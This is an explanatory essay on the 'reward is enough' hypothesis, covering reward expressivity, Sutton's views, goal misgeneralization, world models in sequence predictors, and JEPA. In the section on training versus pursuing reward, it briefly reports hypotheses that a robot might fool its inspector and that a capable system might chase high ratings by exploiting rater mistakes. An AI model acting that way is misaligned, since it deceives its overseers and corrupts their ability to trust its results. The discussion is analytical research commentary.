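Maximising a weighted sum of rewards can rule out the best choice. Suppose a forager needs some food and some safety every day and has three possible routines. The bold routine scores 10 for food and 0 for safety each day, the timid one scores 0 and 10, and the balanced one scores 4 and 4. The forager should choose the balanced routine, because only that one provides both. But with weights of w on food and 1 − w on safety, the bold routine totals 10w, the timid one 10(1 − w), and the balanced one 4. Whatever w is, either the bold or the timid routine totals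 at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced one.

This rules out weighted sums but not every single-number reward. For example, a reward equal to the smaller of the day's two totals gives the balanced routine 4 and the others 0. Silver and colleagues say that one number can represent attitudes to risk as well as weighted combinations, and they regard learning with several rewards as a special case that a general method would cover.

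The remaining objection is practical. If an agent has learned only the combined number and its owner then decides that safety matters more, the agent has to relearn the value of everything it does, whereas one that kept separate estimates for food and safety can recombine them at once. Vamplew and co-authors also worry that when safety is just one more term in a sum, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh any amount of danger. These points concern which design is wise and have little bearing on the claim about where abilities come from.

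### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

*Reward is enough* assumes that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals. Sutton's reward hypothesis is a related but separate idea. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and found exceptions. Precup and Singh co-wrote both that paper and *Reward is enough*.

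A Markov reward depends only on the latest situation, the action taken in it and what followed. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who has a task in mind and must choose such a reward for a learner. The designer might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events. The researchers prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

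Their simplest example has two states and two actions in each. Suppose Bob is a security robot that visits two doors in turn and either locks or opens each one. Alice accepts any policy that locks at least one door, and wants all acceptable policies to count as equally good. The rewards for locking the doors are L₁ and L₂, and the rewards for opening them are O₁ and O₂.

| Policy | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
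|---|---|---|
| Lock both | L₁ + L₂ | Yes |
| Lock only the first | L₁ + O₂ | Yes |
| Lock only the second | O₁ + L₂ | Yes |
| Open both | O₁ + O₂ | No |

If the first two rows are equal, L₂ must equal O₂. If the first and third are equal, L₁ must equal O₁. But then opening both doors earns the same as everything else, so Bob has no reason to avoid it.

Alice can avoid this problem by requiring only that the acceptable policies beat the bad one. A reward of 1 for each locked door then works, because the four totals become 2, 1, 1 and 0. For some tasks, even this weaker requirement can't be met. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". The equivalent for doors is that both must be locked or both must be open. The two acceptable policies earn L₁ + L₂ and O₁ + O₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn L₁ + O₂ and O₁ + L₂. Each pair adds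 up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice picks. For a similar reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If an even mixture is optimal, then so is playing rock every time.

Memory solves this problem, because if Bob's current state includes what he did at the other door, Alice can reward him when the two actions match. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the whole past partly because these become much harder to learn as the past gets longer. Their result therefore shows a limit of one convenient kind of reward, while Silver and colleagues allow their environments to depend on history. Silver and colleagues also ask a different question, which is whether maximising reward produces abilities such as memory and planning. A squirrel's hunger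 could still produce those abilities even though some tasks have no Markov reward.

### What a goal must be like to fit into one number

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues establish which goals a reward can represent. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent this ranking if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

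| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are either ranked or equally good | Justice and mercy, if nothing makes them comparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Apple over banana, banana over chocolate, chocolate over apple |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options leaves their order unchanged | Apple over banana, but banana over apple once each comes with an even chance of chocolate instead |
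| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk to a life, however small, for any sum of money |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ from 0 to 1 | A heavy lunch that turns "dinner over a walk" into "a walk over dinner" |

The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for every history, such that the better prospect always has the higher expected utility. This is enough to define a kind of reward. If the agent's reward after each event is the change in u, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating each reward requires remembering the whole history so far, which a limited agent or observer may not be able to do.

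The fifth axiom removes this burden. With it, the utility of an experience t followed by a future h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) depends on t alone. Suppose two futures are worth 10 and 4, and a dull train journey has r = 1 and γ = 0.5. With the journey first they are worth 6 and 3, so the gap has shrunk from 6 to 3 but the order is the same. The heavy lunch reverses the order, which no γ between 0 and 1 can do. As with the doors, richer information would help. If the agent's observations include how full it is, eating dinner on a full stomach becomes a different experience with its own reward.

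A Go player who cares only about the chance of winning satisfies all five axioms, but some human purposes do not fit them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals that are incomparable or incommensurable, and recommends knowing this before writing down a reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that Bowling and colleagues also rely on assumptions about how rewards relate to preferences, and that nobody has fully explored the alternatives. These points do not show that intelligence needs goals that break the axioms, but they do mean that anyone who says "just give it a reward" overlooks a decision about which human purposes to leave out or simplify.

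### A reward can define a goal and still teach too slowly

Even a perfectly expressed goal may be useless for learning. For example, a reward of 1 for opening a safe with a ten-digit code defines the task completely, but wrong codes give the learner no hint, so it will need about five billion attempts on average. Hinton's complaint about "wimpy" rewards is a milder form of this worry.

Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can learn from everything it observes, without waiting for the reward. Its value function turns a distant reward into frequent feedback. In Sutton's example, capturing a piece immediately raises a chess player's forecast of winning, and that rise reinforces the capture long before the game ends. An agent can also learn to predict its surroundings and use the predictions to plan, or learn by watching others.

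This answer works well for chess, where positions resemble one another and some are visibly closer to a win. It doesn't help with the safe, because all the wrong codes look equally bad. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner will need, and accept that it will fail in some artificial environments. The argument for reward as a practical route to general intelligence depends on whether the real world is more like chess or more like the safe, which presumably varies from one part of it to another.

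### Sutton on goals and understanding

Sutton went further than *Reward is enough* in a 2025 interview (*Richard Sutton*) with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "For me, having a goal is the essence of intelligence," he said, and a system without one is just "a behaving system". He follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

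Sutton denied that large language models have goals. Patel suggested that their goal is next-token prediction, in which a model learns to assign high probability to the next piece of text. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world, since the text arrives whether or not the model predicted it. Without a goal, he argued, nothing makes one reply better than another, so the model can't find out during a conversation what it should have said. He also denied that large language models have a model of the world, a claim that depends on what a model can learn from prediction.

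Sutton's point about goals is correct but limited, because a training method without a goal doesn't show that the resulting model lacks one. Developers also no longer train language models on prediction alone. When Patel brought up models that had learned to solve olympiad problems through reinforcement learning, Sutton agreed that in mathematics "they can have a goal to find the proof". He then objected instead that the empirical world, unlike mathematics, has to be learned from its consequences.

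Patel then asked what the reward of a general learner would be. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton said. His examples were winning for a chess player, perhaps getting nuts for a squirrel, and avoiding pain and seeking pleasure for animals generally. He added that the agent should also be rewarded for increasing its understanding of its environment, which would be a kind of curiosity.

This is a substantial concession to the argument from Go. When asked what plays the role of winning for general intelligence, one of the best-known advocates of reward named nothing specific and said almost anything would do. He then added understanding separately, which would be unnecessary if pursuing nuts or pebbles reliably produced it. A defender can say that curiosity is only a way to get more nuts later, and *Reward is enough* allows an agent's internal reward to differ from its designer's goal.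 But someone still has to specify that internal reward, and therefore say what counts as a gain in understanding.

Sutton conceded more when Patel asked whether reward carries enough information to learn a job from. He answered, "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." In his design, an agent has a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its situation, and a model of what its actions lead to. The agent learns the model from what happens after it acts, and rewards are only "a small, crucial part" of that model. meanderingmoose said much the same about where knowledge of the world comes from, but the two disagree about whether the learner needs a goal. Sutton thinks the goal determines which actions are right, even if it teaches the agent little about the world.

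Patel also passed on a question from the philosopher Toby Ord. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned each of its games in a separate training run, and Ord wondered whether reward carries so little information that a learner can master only one thing at a time. Sutton said the researchers had not been aiming for one agent across all the games, and that for a person chess and Atari are different situations in the same life. But he also said that no current method reliably makes learning in one situation improve behaviour in another: "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." Patel disagreed, citing language models' progress in mathematics and programming. If Sutton is right, his remark weakens *Reward is enough* more than most of the published replies do, because a learner can develop general intelligence from a single varied life only if it can apply what it learns in one situation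 to others.

### Rewards taken from the world

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton published a manifesto, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predicted that agents would learn mainly from their own experience, which would eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems. Such an agent would keep adapting over months or years and use an internal model to predict the results of its actions.

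The manifesto also proposes "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action in the world. When a person rates an AI's fitness plan after reading it, the rating reflects what they expect the plan to do. A grounded reward would instead use the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps after they follow the plan. Since no single measurement suits every purpose, Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine measurements to suit the user's request, and that the user's later satisfaction could be used to correct the combination.

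In the 2021 paper, almost any reward was supposed to be enough, even one for collecting pebbles. Here the reward changes with the user's request and draws on many measurements, and a person has to keep correcting it. The change is sensible for a product, which has to do what its user wants as well as be clever. But the objective is no longer given in advance, as it is in Go, and working out what the user wants has become part of the learning problem.

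Both men have since founded companies on these ideas. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) describes the aim as a "superlearner" that would discover general knowledge without large collections of human data, on the model of AlphaZero's self-play. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that three of its six new co-founders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The funding reflects what investors think of Silver's record, but it is not evidence that the approach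 works outside games.

Sutton champions reward, but the published plans of Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed, have little to do with choosing one. The company's first priority is a network that can keep learning without overwriting what it already knows. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 conversation, Sutton calls fluent language a great scientific breakthrough and puts it at 20 to 25 percent of intelligence. Much of what he thinks is missing concerns knowledge. He says the field has no example of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. That is too strong, since MuZero did both in board games and Atari, and Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on concepts the system discovers for itself.

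### Being trained on a reward and pursuing it

"Reward-maximising agent" can describe how a system came about or what it is trying to do, and the two can be very different. If reproductive success is the reward that shaped squirrels, they still pursue food, mates and safety rather than reproductive success itself. Pursuing those things led to offspring in the places where their ancestors lived.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the corresponding argument about artificial systems in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Consider one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning. After the agent takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the method changes the parameters θ by

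Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that would make the action more probable, and α is a small constant. A reward of 2 changes the parameters twice as much as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 does not change them. The reward R only scales the adjustment, so the formula does not require the network to receive R as an input or to represent it.

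The kitchen robot in *Reward is enough* earns its reward when an inspector finds the kitchen clean. Training strengthens whatever the robot did before the reward, such as spotting dirty plates and carrying them to the sink. The robot may end up with a strong tendency to deal with dirty plates but none to seek the inspector's verdict. On Turner's view, it would come to seek the verdict for its own sake only if training happened to strengthen thinking aimed at it, for instance after the robot found a way to fool the inspector.

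Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated such a gap in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent was rewarded only for reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often used that skill to run past the coin to the far end instead of reaching what it had been rewarded for.

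More varied training can reduce this failure if the designers know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. In a richer environment, many features may occur together throughout training but not afterwards, and the designers would have to guess which ones.

A second reply is that Turner's argument applies only to some designs. It doesn't cover AlphaZero's search or AIXI's calculations, which explicitly use the reward or a forecast of it to choose actions. In a third reply, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable system that understands how people are training it might do best by pursuing high ratings directly, because it would also earn reward when its raters make mistakes, while an honest system would lose out. Turner's argument suggests that training may still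 not find the highest-scoring policy, since it can only strengthen what the system already does. How often training does find that policy is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems.

*Reward is enough* is consistent with all of this, because its hypothesis requires only behaviour that earns reward. Sutton's claim that intelligence requires a goal is more vulnerable. The CoinRun agent may have the goal of reaching the far end, or it may just have a habit of running right and jumping over whatever is in the way. It is equally skilled either way, so whether it counts as intelligent under Sutton's definition depends on its inner workings, which neither its reward nor its score reveals.

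## Can predicting what comes next stand in for understanding?

When Sutton told Patel that language models have no model of the world, he was rejecting next-token prediction, the most successful stand-in for a goal so far. It is a precise training objective that isn't tied to a particular task. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text.

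Prediction may be a route to understanding because predicting well sometimes requires working something out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which the text of a murder mystery is about to name the criminal. A model that can predict the name must have worked out from the evidence who did it. Predicting a text can therefore require abilities that writing it did not, since a novelist can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards.

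### Prediction as compression

The link between prediction and knowledge has an exact form. Suppose two people agree on a code of 0s and 1s for daily weather reports. If the receiver is to know where each codeword ends, no codeword may begin with another one, so a codeword of n bits uses up a share 2^(−n) of all the possible codes. The shares can't add up to more than 1. The average message is shortest when each event's share equals its probability p, which gives

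n = −log₂ p

If the chances are 1/2 for sun, 1/4 for cloud, and 1/8 each for rain and snow, the best codewords are 0, 10, 110 and 111. They average 1.75 bits a day, while a code that treats all four alike needs 2. When −log₂ p isn't a whole number, encoding many events together brings the average number of bits per event very close to the average of −log₂ p.

In the murder mystery, a reader who is equally unsure about ten suspects gives the right name a probability of 0.1, which costs 3.32 bits. A reader who has solved the case and gives it 0.9 pays only 0.15. Costs add up over a text because probabilities multiply, so a model's total loss on a text is also the length of the file that someone could compress the text into with its help. (Researchers usually report loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

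Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor in the 1960s. It gives every program whose output begins with the data seen so far a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, and predicts by weighted vote. Suppose the data are 0101010101. If the shortest program that repeats "01" forever has 10 bits, and the shortest one that prints these digits and then only 1s has 20, the first gets 1,024 times the weight of the second. Between these two programs, 0 gets 99.9% of the vote for the next digit.

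Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI, makes its predictions from a weighted mixture of programs. If the process that generates the data has a program of K bits, the mixture includes that program with a weight of about 2^(−K). The mixture therefore gives any data at least about 2^(−K) times the probability that the true process gives them, so encoding the data using the mixture takes at most about K more bits than using the true process. For a 1,000-bit program, that is at most about 1,000 extra bits in total, however long the data go on. The choice of reference machine matters less here than in Legg and Hutter's score, because it adds at most a fixed number of bits, which are spread over more and more data. Like AIXI, Solomonoff induction is uncomputable.

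Hutter turned the idea into a contest in 2006. The Hutter Prize pays for improvements in compressing an extract from English Wikipedia, now a gigabyte long, and counts the decompression program towards the compressed size. In the comments on *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011), a commenter asked the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel why this wasn't a measure of progress that nobody could game. Goertzel agreed that a human-like mind attached to a compressor would probably do very well. But he thought the easiest way to make modest gains was to tweak the statistics of existing compressors, which wouldn't bring such a mind any closer. He thought dramatic gains were extremely hard, and doubted that gains in between were feasible. He also called the whole discussion "pretty qualitative and hand-wavy".

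His point about small gains still holds, but large language models now predict text far better than the compressors of 2011 and do many other things as well, without obviously being human-like minds. The prize could hardly measure this progress. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending them along to unpack a one-gigabyte file would defeat the purpose of compressing it.

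### From GPT-3 to the scaling law

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens and described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020). To people's surprise, a user could write a few examples of a task followed by a new case, and GPT-3 would often complete the case correctly with no change to its parameters.

On the internet, there are English sentences followed by their French translations, questions followed by their answers, and "48 + 76 =" followed by 124. Predicting these passages well means translating, answering and adding. No one had to list the tasks, because people had already written them down, but the range of tasks that prediction covers therefore depends on what people write.

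Loss falls smoothly as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because writers are never fully predictable. With loss measured in nats per token, the fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data takes about a hundred times the computation, but lowers the loss only to about 1.81. A later reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues put E at 1.82, so its exact value is uncertain.

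When a model's loss falls on text it has not seen, the model has found some regularity that holds beyond its training data. That is a kind of progress, and the loss, unlike an Elo rating, doesn't depend on the opponents. But the loss is an average, so it doesn't identify which regularity the model found.

Suppose two predictors are tested on a text in which one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. Both have an average loss of 3 bits on every other token. The first can add and assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01 bits. The second can predict only that a two-digit number comes next, so it spreads its probability evenly over about 100 candidates, for a loss of 6.6 bits. Their average losses over the whole text are 2.9997 and 3.0004 bits per token. If the second were also better at placing commas, by as little as a thousandth of a bit per token, it would have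 the lower average loss despite being unable to add.

Something similar happened within the GPT-3 family. Brown and colleagues found that the full model got two-digit additions right nearly every time and three-digit ones 80% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit additions right and nearly always failed at longer ones, although the loss fell smoothly from the smaller model to the larger.

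### Looking for a world inside the predictor

An average score can't show what a model has learned, so researchers train small models on systems whose workings are completely known. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. They trained a model on lists of moves to predict the next legal one, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. The move it rated most likely was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

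They then trained probes, small separate networks meant to read a fact from the main network's internal activity. The probes could tell whether a given square was empty, black or white, with an error of 1.7%. The researchers also altered the activity so that a probe would report a flipped disc, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This second experiment is more impressive because it shows that the information affects the model's predictions. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found a simpler encoding, in which each disc is represented as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

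Legal moves alone are weak evidence of understanding, though, as an example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A "model" that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the discs already played, yet it proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since columns are rarely full.

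Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They turned taxi trips into sequences of an origin, a destination and compass directions, and trained models to predict the next token. They trained one model only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third on random walks through the streets. The first model found valid routes between new pairs of places almost every time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

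Vafa and colleagues then asked whether each model's predictions were consistent with any map. Two trips that have reached the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. If either differs, some continuation should be possible for one trip but not the other. The researchers also forced random detours on the models by replacing a chosen turn with another legal one.

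| Training routes | Next turns that are legal | Recognises the same situation | Finds what separates two situations | Valid routes when 1% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Shortest on altered maps | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% |

(A true map would score 1 in the two middle columns.) The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model, the best of the three, and it still contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Sequences from the real map, with random errors added at the model's error rate, gave a much more sensible map, so random errors alone don't explain these defects.

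All three models had the same training objective, so something else must explain the differences between them. Size is probably not the only reason. The random-walk model had more data, but the altered-map model had over ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model and about 17 times as many parameters, and it handled detours no better. A more plausible reason is that data containing only the best routes doesn't show what happens after a wrong turn. The Othello models fit this explanation too. The one trained on random legal games passed the consistency tests, while one trained on championship games failed most of them.

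The same paper tested language models on seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different further statements after each, and it scored 0.21 on recognising that the situations were the same. These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show the limits of later models.

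### Kepler or Newton?

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a predictive model makes the same advance, from predicting orbits to explaining them. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

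The researchers then trained the model a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², for masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart. For each of five samples of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the model's answers, and they got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which ignores distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison system that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities.

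Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They attached arbitrary labels to board positions, trained models on a few examples, and checked whether different move orders leading to the same board got the same label. A transformer (the design behind GPT-3) that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and one with no earlier training scored 0.71. When they trained models to draw the whole board, the drawings often had mistakes but still implied the right set of legal moves. The predictors seem to have kept about as much information about the board as their objective required. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, since a network can contain information about the board without using it to learn something new.

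Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbital failure to how the data were encoded. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each its own token, so the model began with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It never fully learned how the bins were ordered, and without accurate positions it could hardly compute distances or forces. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added a little noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors.

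What the model learned then depended on how many past positions it had available. With the last 100, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions give the planet's location and velocity, which is all that Newton's law requires, but they are too few to fit an ellipse.

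The model with the longer memory predicted better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for prediction as a training objective, since choosing the model with the lowest loss would mean choosing the Keplerian one. To get the Newtonian one, the researchers had to impose a restriction that they knew suited the answer, and had to know to look for force. They speculate, plausibly, that only a Newtonian kind of model would cope with radically new situations.

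Another remedy is to make the model predict further ahead. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tries this on the Manhattan routes, training models to predict several future tokens at a time instead of one. Like the orbital work, it uses small transformers built for the purpose, so neither paper directly measures what the largest current language models have learned about the world.

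### What a person would say and what will happen

Patel put to Sutton the optimistic view that a system would have to build a model of the world to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton replied that imitating people who have a model of the world is different from having one. In Patel's transcript, Sutton says language models have "the ability to predict what a person would say" but cannot predict what will happen.

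Patel pointed out that a language model will predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton didn't count this as a prediction "in the substantive sense", because a different response would neither surprise the model nor change it. Patel answered that models do change course within a conversation, for example when they abandon a failing approach to a mathematics problem and try another. He added that next-token prediction means predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton regarded the next token as the model's own action, which is different from the world's response to that action.

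One complaint is that a language model's parameters usually stay fixed once people start using it. This is a real limitation on later learning, but a system could predict consequences very well without improving further. A separate complaint is that text records what people say rather than what happens. This is only partly true, because text also includes laboratory notes, match reports and error messages from programs, and predicting the next line of those well requires some knowledge of what happened.

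The taxi experiment suggests that each man is partly right. Routes chosen by someone who already knows the best way are close to what Sutton means by imitation, and models trained on them broke down after a few unexpected turns. Random walks are more like the record of a learner trying things out, and they produced a much more robust model. But that model also learned by next-token prediction, so its advantage may come from data that show the consequences of many different actions, including bad ones. Developers now also train language models on answers that a program can check, which lets the models learn from some of the consequences of their own answers.

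### What counts as understanding

Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer discuss the survey in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). In their view, human understanding rests on concepts, which are compact mental models of things, causes and situations. People can use concepts to explain, to imagine how things might have gone differently, and to handle new cases after very little experience.

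Mitchell and Krakauer worry that models can do well on tests by using shortcuts. One language model came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments, but it was relying on cue words such as "not", and its score fell to chance once researchers removed them. They also think there could be a kind of understanding unlike the human one, based on far more correlations than a person could hold in mind and suited to different problems. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set a stricter condition in 2020, arguing that meaning links words to something outside language, so a system that has seen only words can't learn it, however well it predicts.

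The orbital model with the long memory shows how much these standards differ. It has a compact and correct description of an orbit, and a probe can find it, which would satisfy most people who were impressed by Othello-GPT. Liu and colleagues say the model lacks scientific understanding because it represents the curve of the orbit but not the mechanism that produces it. Sutton would presumably ask what it predicts if someone pushes the planet. The model has never had physical contact with anything, so Bender and Koller's condition would have to be adapted before it could apply.

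Testing each ability separately seems more useful than arguing over which standard counts as understanding. A model can be good at predicting consequences, handling new cases or reusing knowledge for other purposes without being good at all three. In these experiments, the Manhattan and orbital models were excellent at predicting consequences in familiar cases, uneven at handling new ones and poor at reusing their knowledge.

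### Predicting less of the picture

Video records what happens as well as what people say, so it seems a natural answer to Sutton. But predicting every pixel of the next second is hard because of details that have little to do with understanding. When a car drives past a tree, the car's path is predictable but the flutter of each leaf isn't, and an error measured over pixels counts both. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed that a learner should instead predict an abstract summary of what comes next. He calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

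One network, called an encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, its representation. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A predictor then guesses the second list from the first, and training reduces the difference between the guess and the actual list. Because the encoders determine what goes into the representations, they can omit details such as the leaves.

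They can also leave out everything. If both encoders turn every video into a list of zeros, the predictor can output zeros and the error is 0. This is called collapse. Next-token prediction avoids it because the text fixes the right answer in advance. The usual remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, rather than training it directly on the prediction error. This works in practice, but there is little theory to explain why. Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025) instead adds a penalty that makes the representations of different inputs spread out evenly in all directions, like a round cloud of points. Encoding every input as zeros then incurs a large penalty. *LeWorldModel* (Maes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of penalty to learn small world models from raw pixels, with only one other term in its loss.

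The largest test so far of using such a model to act is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025). Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings to estimate the results of arm movements. A robot in a new laboratory could then pick up and move unfamiliar objects by predicting the results of several movements and choosing the one that would bring it closest to a picture of the goal. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of pick-and-place attempts. This answers part of Sutton's complaint, because the system predicts the results of its actions, although people still gave it the goal.

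Physical understanding is less consistent. Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of V-JEPA on pairs of videos in which one video showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one standard set, its prediction error was higher for the impossible video 98% of the time, while models that predict pixels were near chance. On IntPhys 2, a harder set that Meta released a few months later, the models tested were mostly near chance, while people were nearly perfect.

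JEPA also gives up a valuable way to compare models. Language models that use the same tokens can be compared by their loss, because it measures how well they predict text that anyone can check. A JEPA predicts its own representation, so its loss may fall only because that representation has become easier to predict. People therefore have to judge progress by some test other than the loss, as they did with AlphaGo Zero.

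### Measuring how much there is to learn

LeCun's case depends on how much of a picture is structure and how much is noise, and Finzi and colleagues propose a way to measure that. They call the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract "epiplexity". For data X and a time limit T, consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

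|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second measures how much of the data still looks random. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every flip is 50–50") does as well as possible. A million repetitions of "01" also have almost none. Program code and ordinary prose, which are less random than coin flips and less repetitive than "01" over and over, have more epiplexity because it takes a long program to capture their long-range patterns.

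The time limit matters because a learner with unlimited time could uncover any disguised pattern. A short program containing the rules of chess and the AlphaZero algorithm can produce AlphaZero's trained network, so the network contains hardly any information by Kolmogorov's measure. But it contains much more information for anyone who can't rerun the training, which takes thousands of processor-hours.

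Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose two models' losses, in bits per token, are recorded at the start of training and after each million tokens. The first model's losses are 8, 6, 5, 4, 4 and the second's are 8, 4, 4, 4, 4. The area is about 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 million bits for the first and 4 million for the second. Both models reach the same final loss, but by this estimate the first had more to learn. The estimate rests on a heuristic and is typically several times higher than a more rigorous but slower one, though the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

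Their best example comes from chess. They trained one model on games written as the moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second task is harder because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position, and it produced both a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the one with the higher loss was clearly better at judging who was ahead. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, in which over 99% of the information was random. This supports LeCun's suspicion about pixels and may help explain why training on text carries over so widely.

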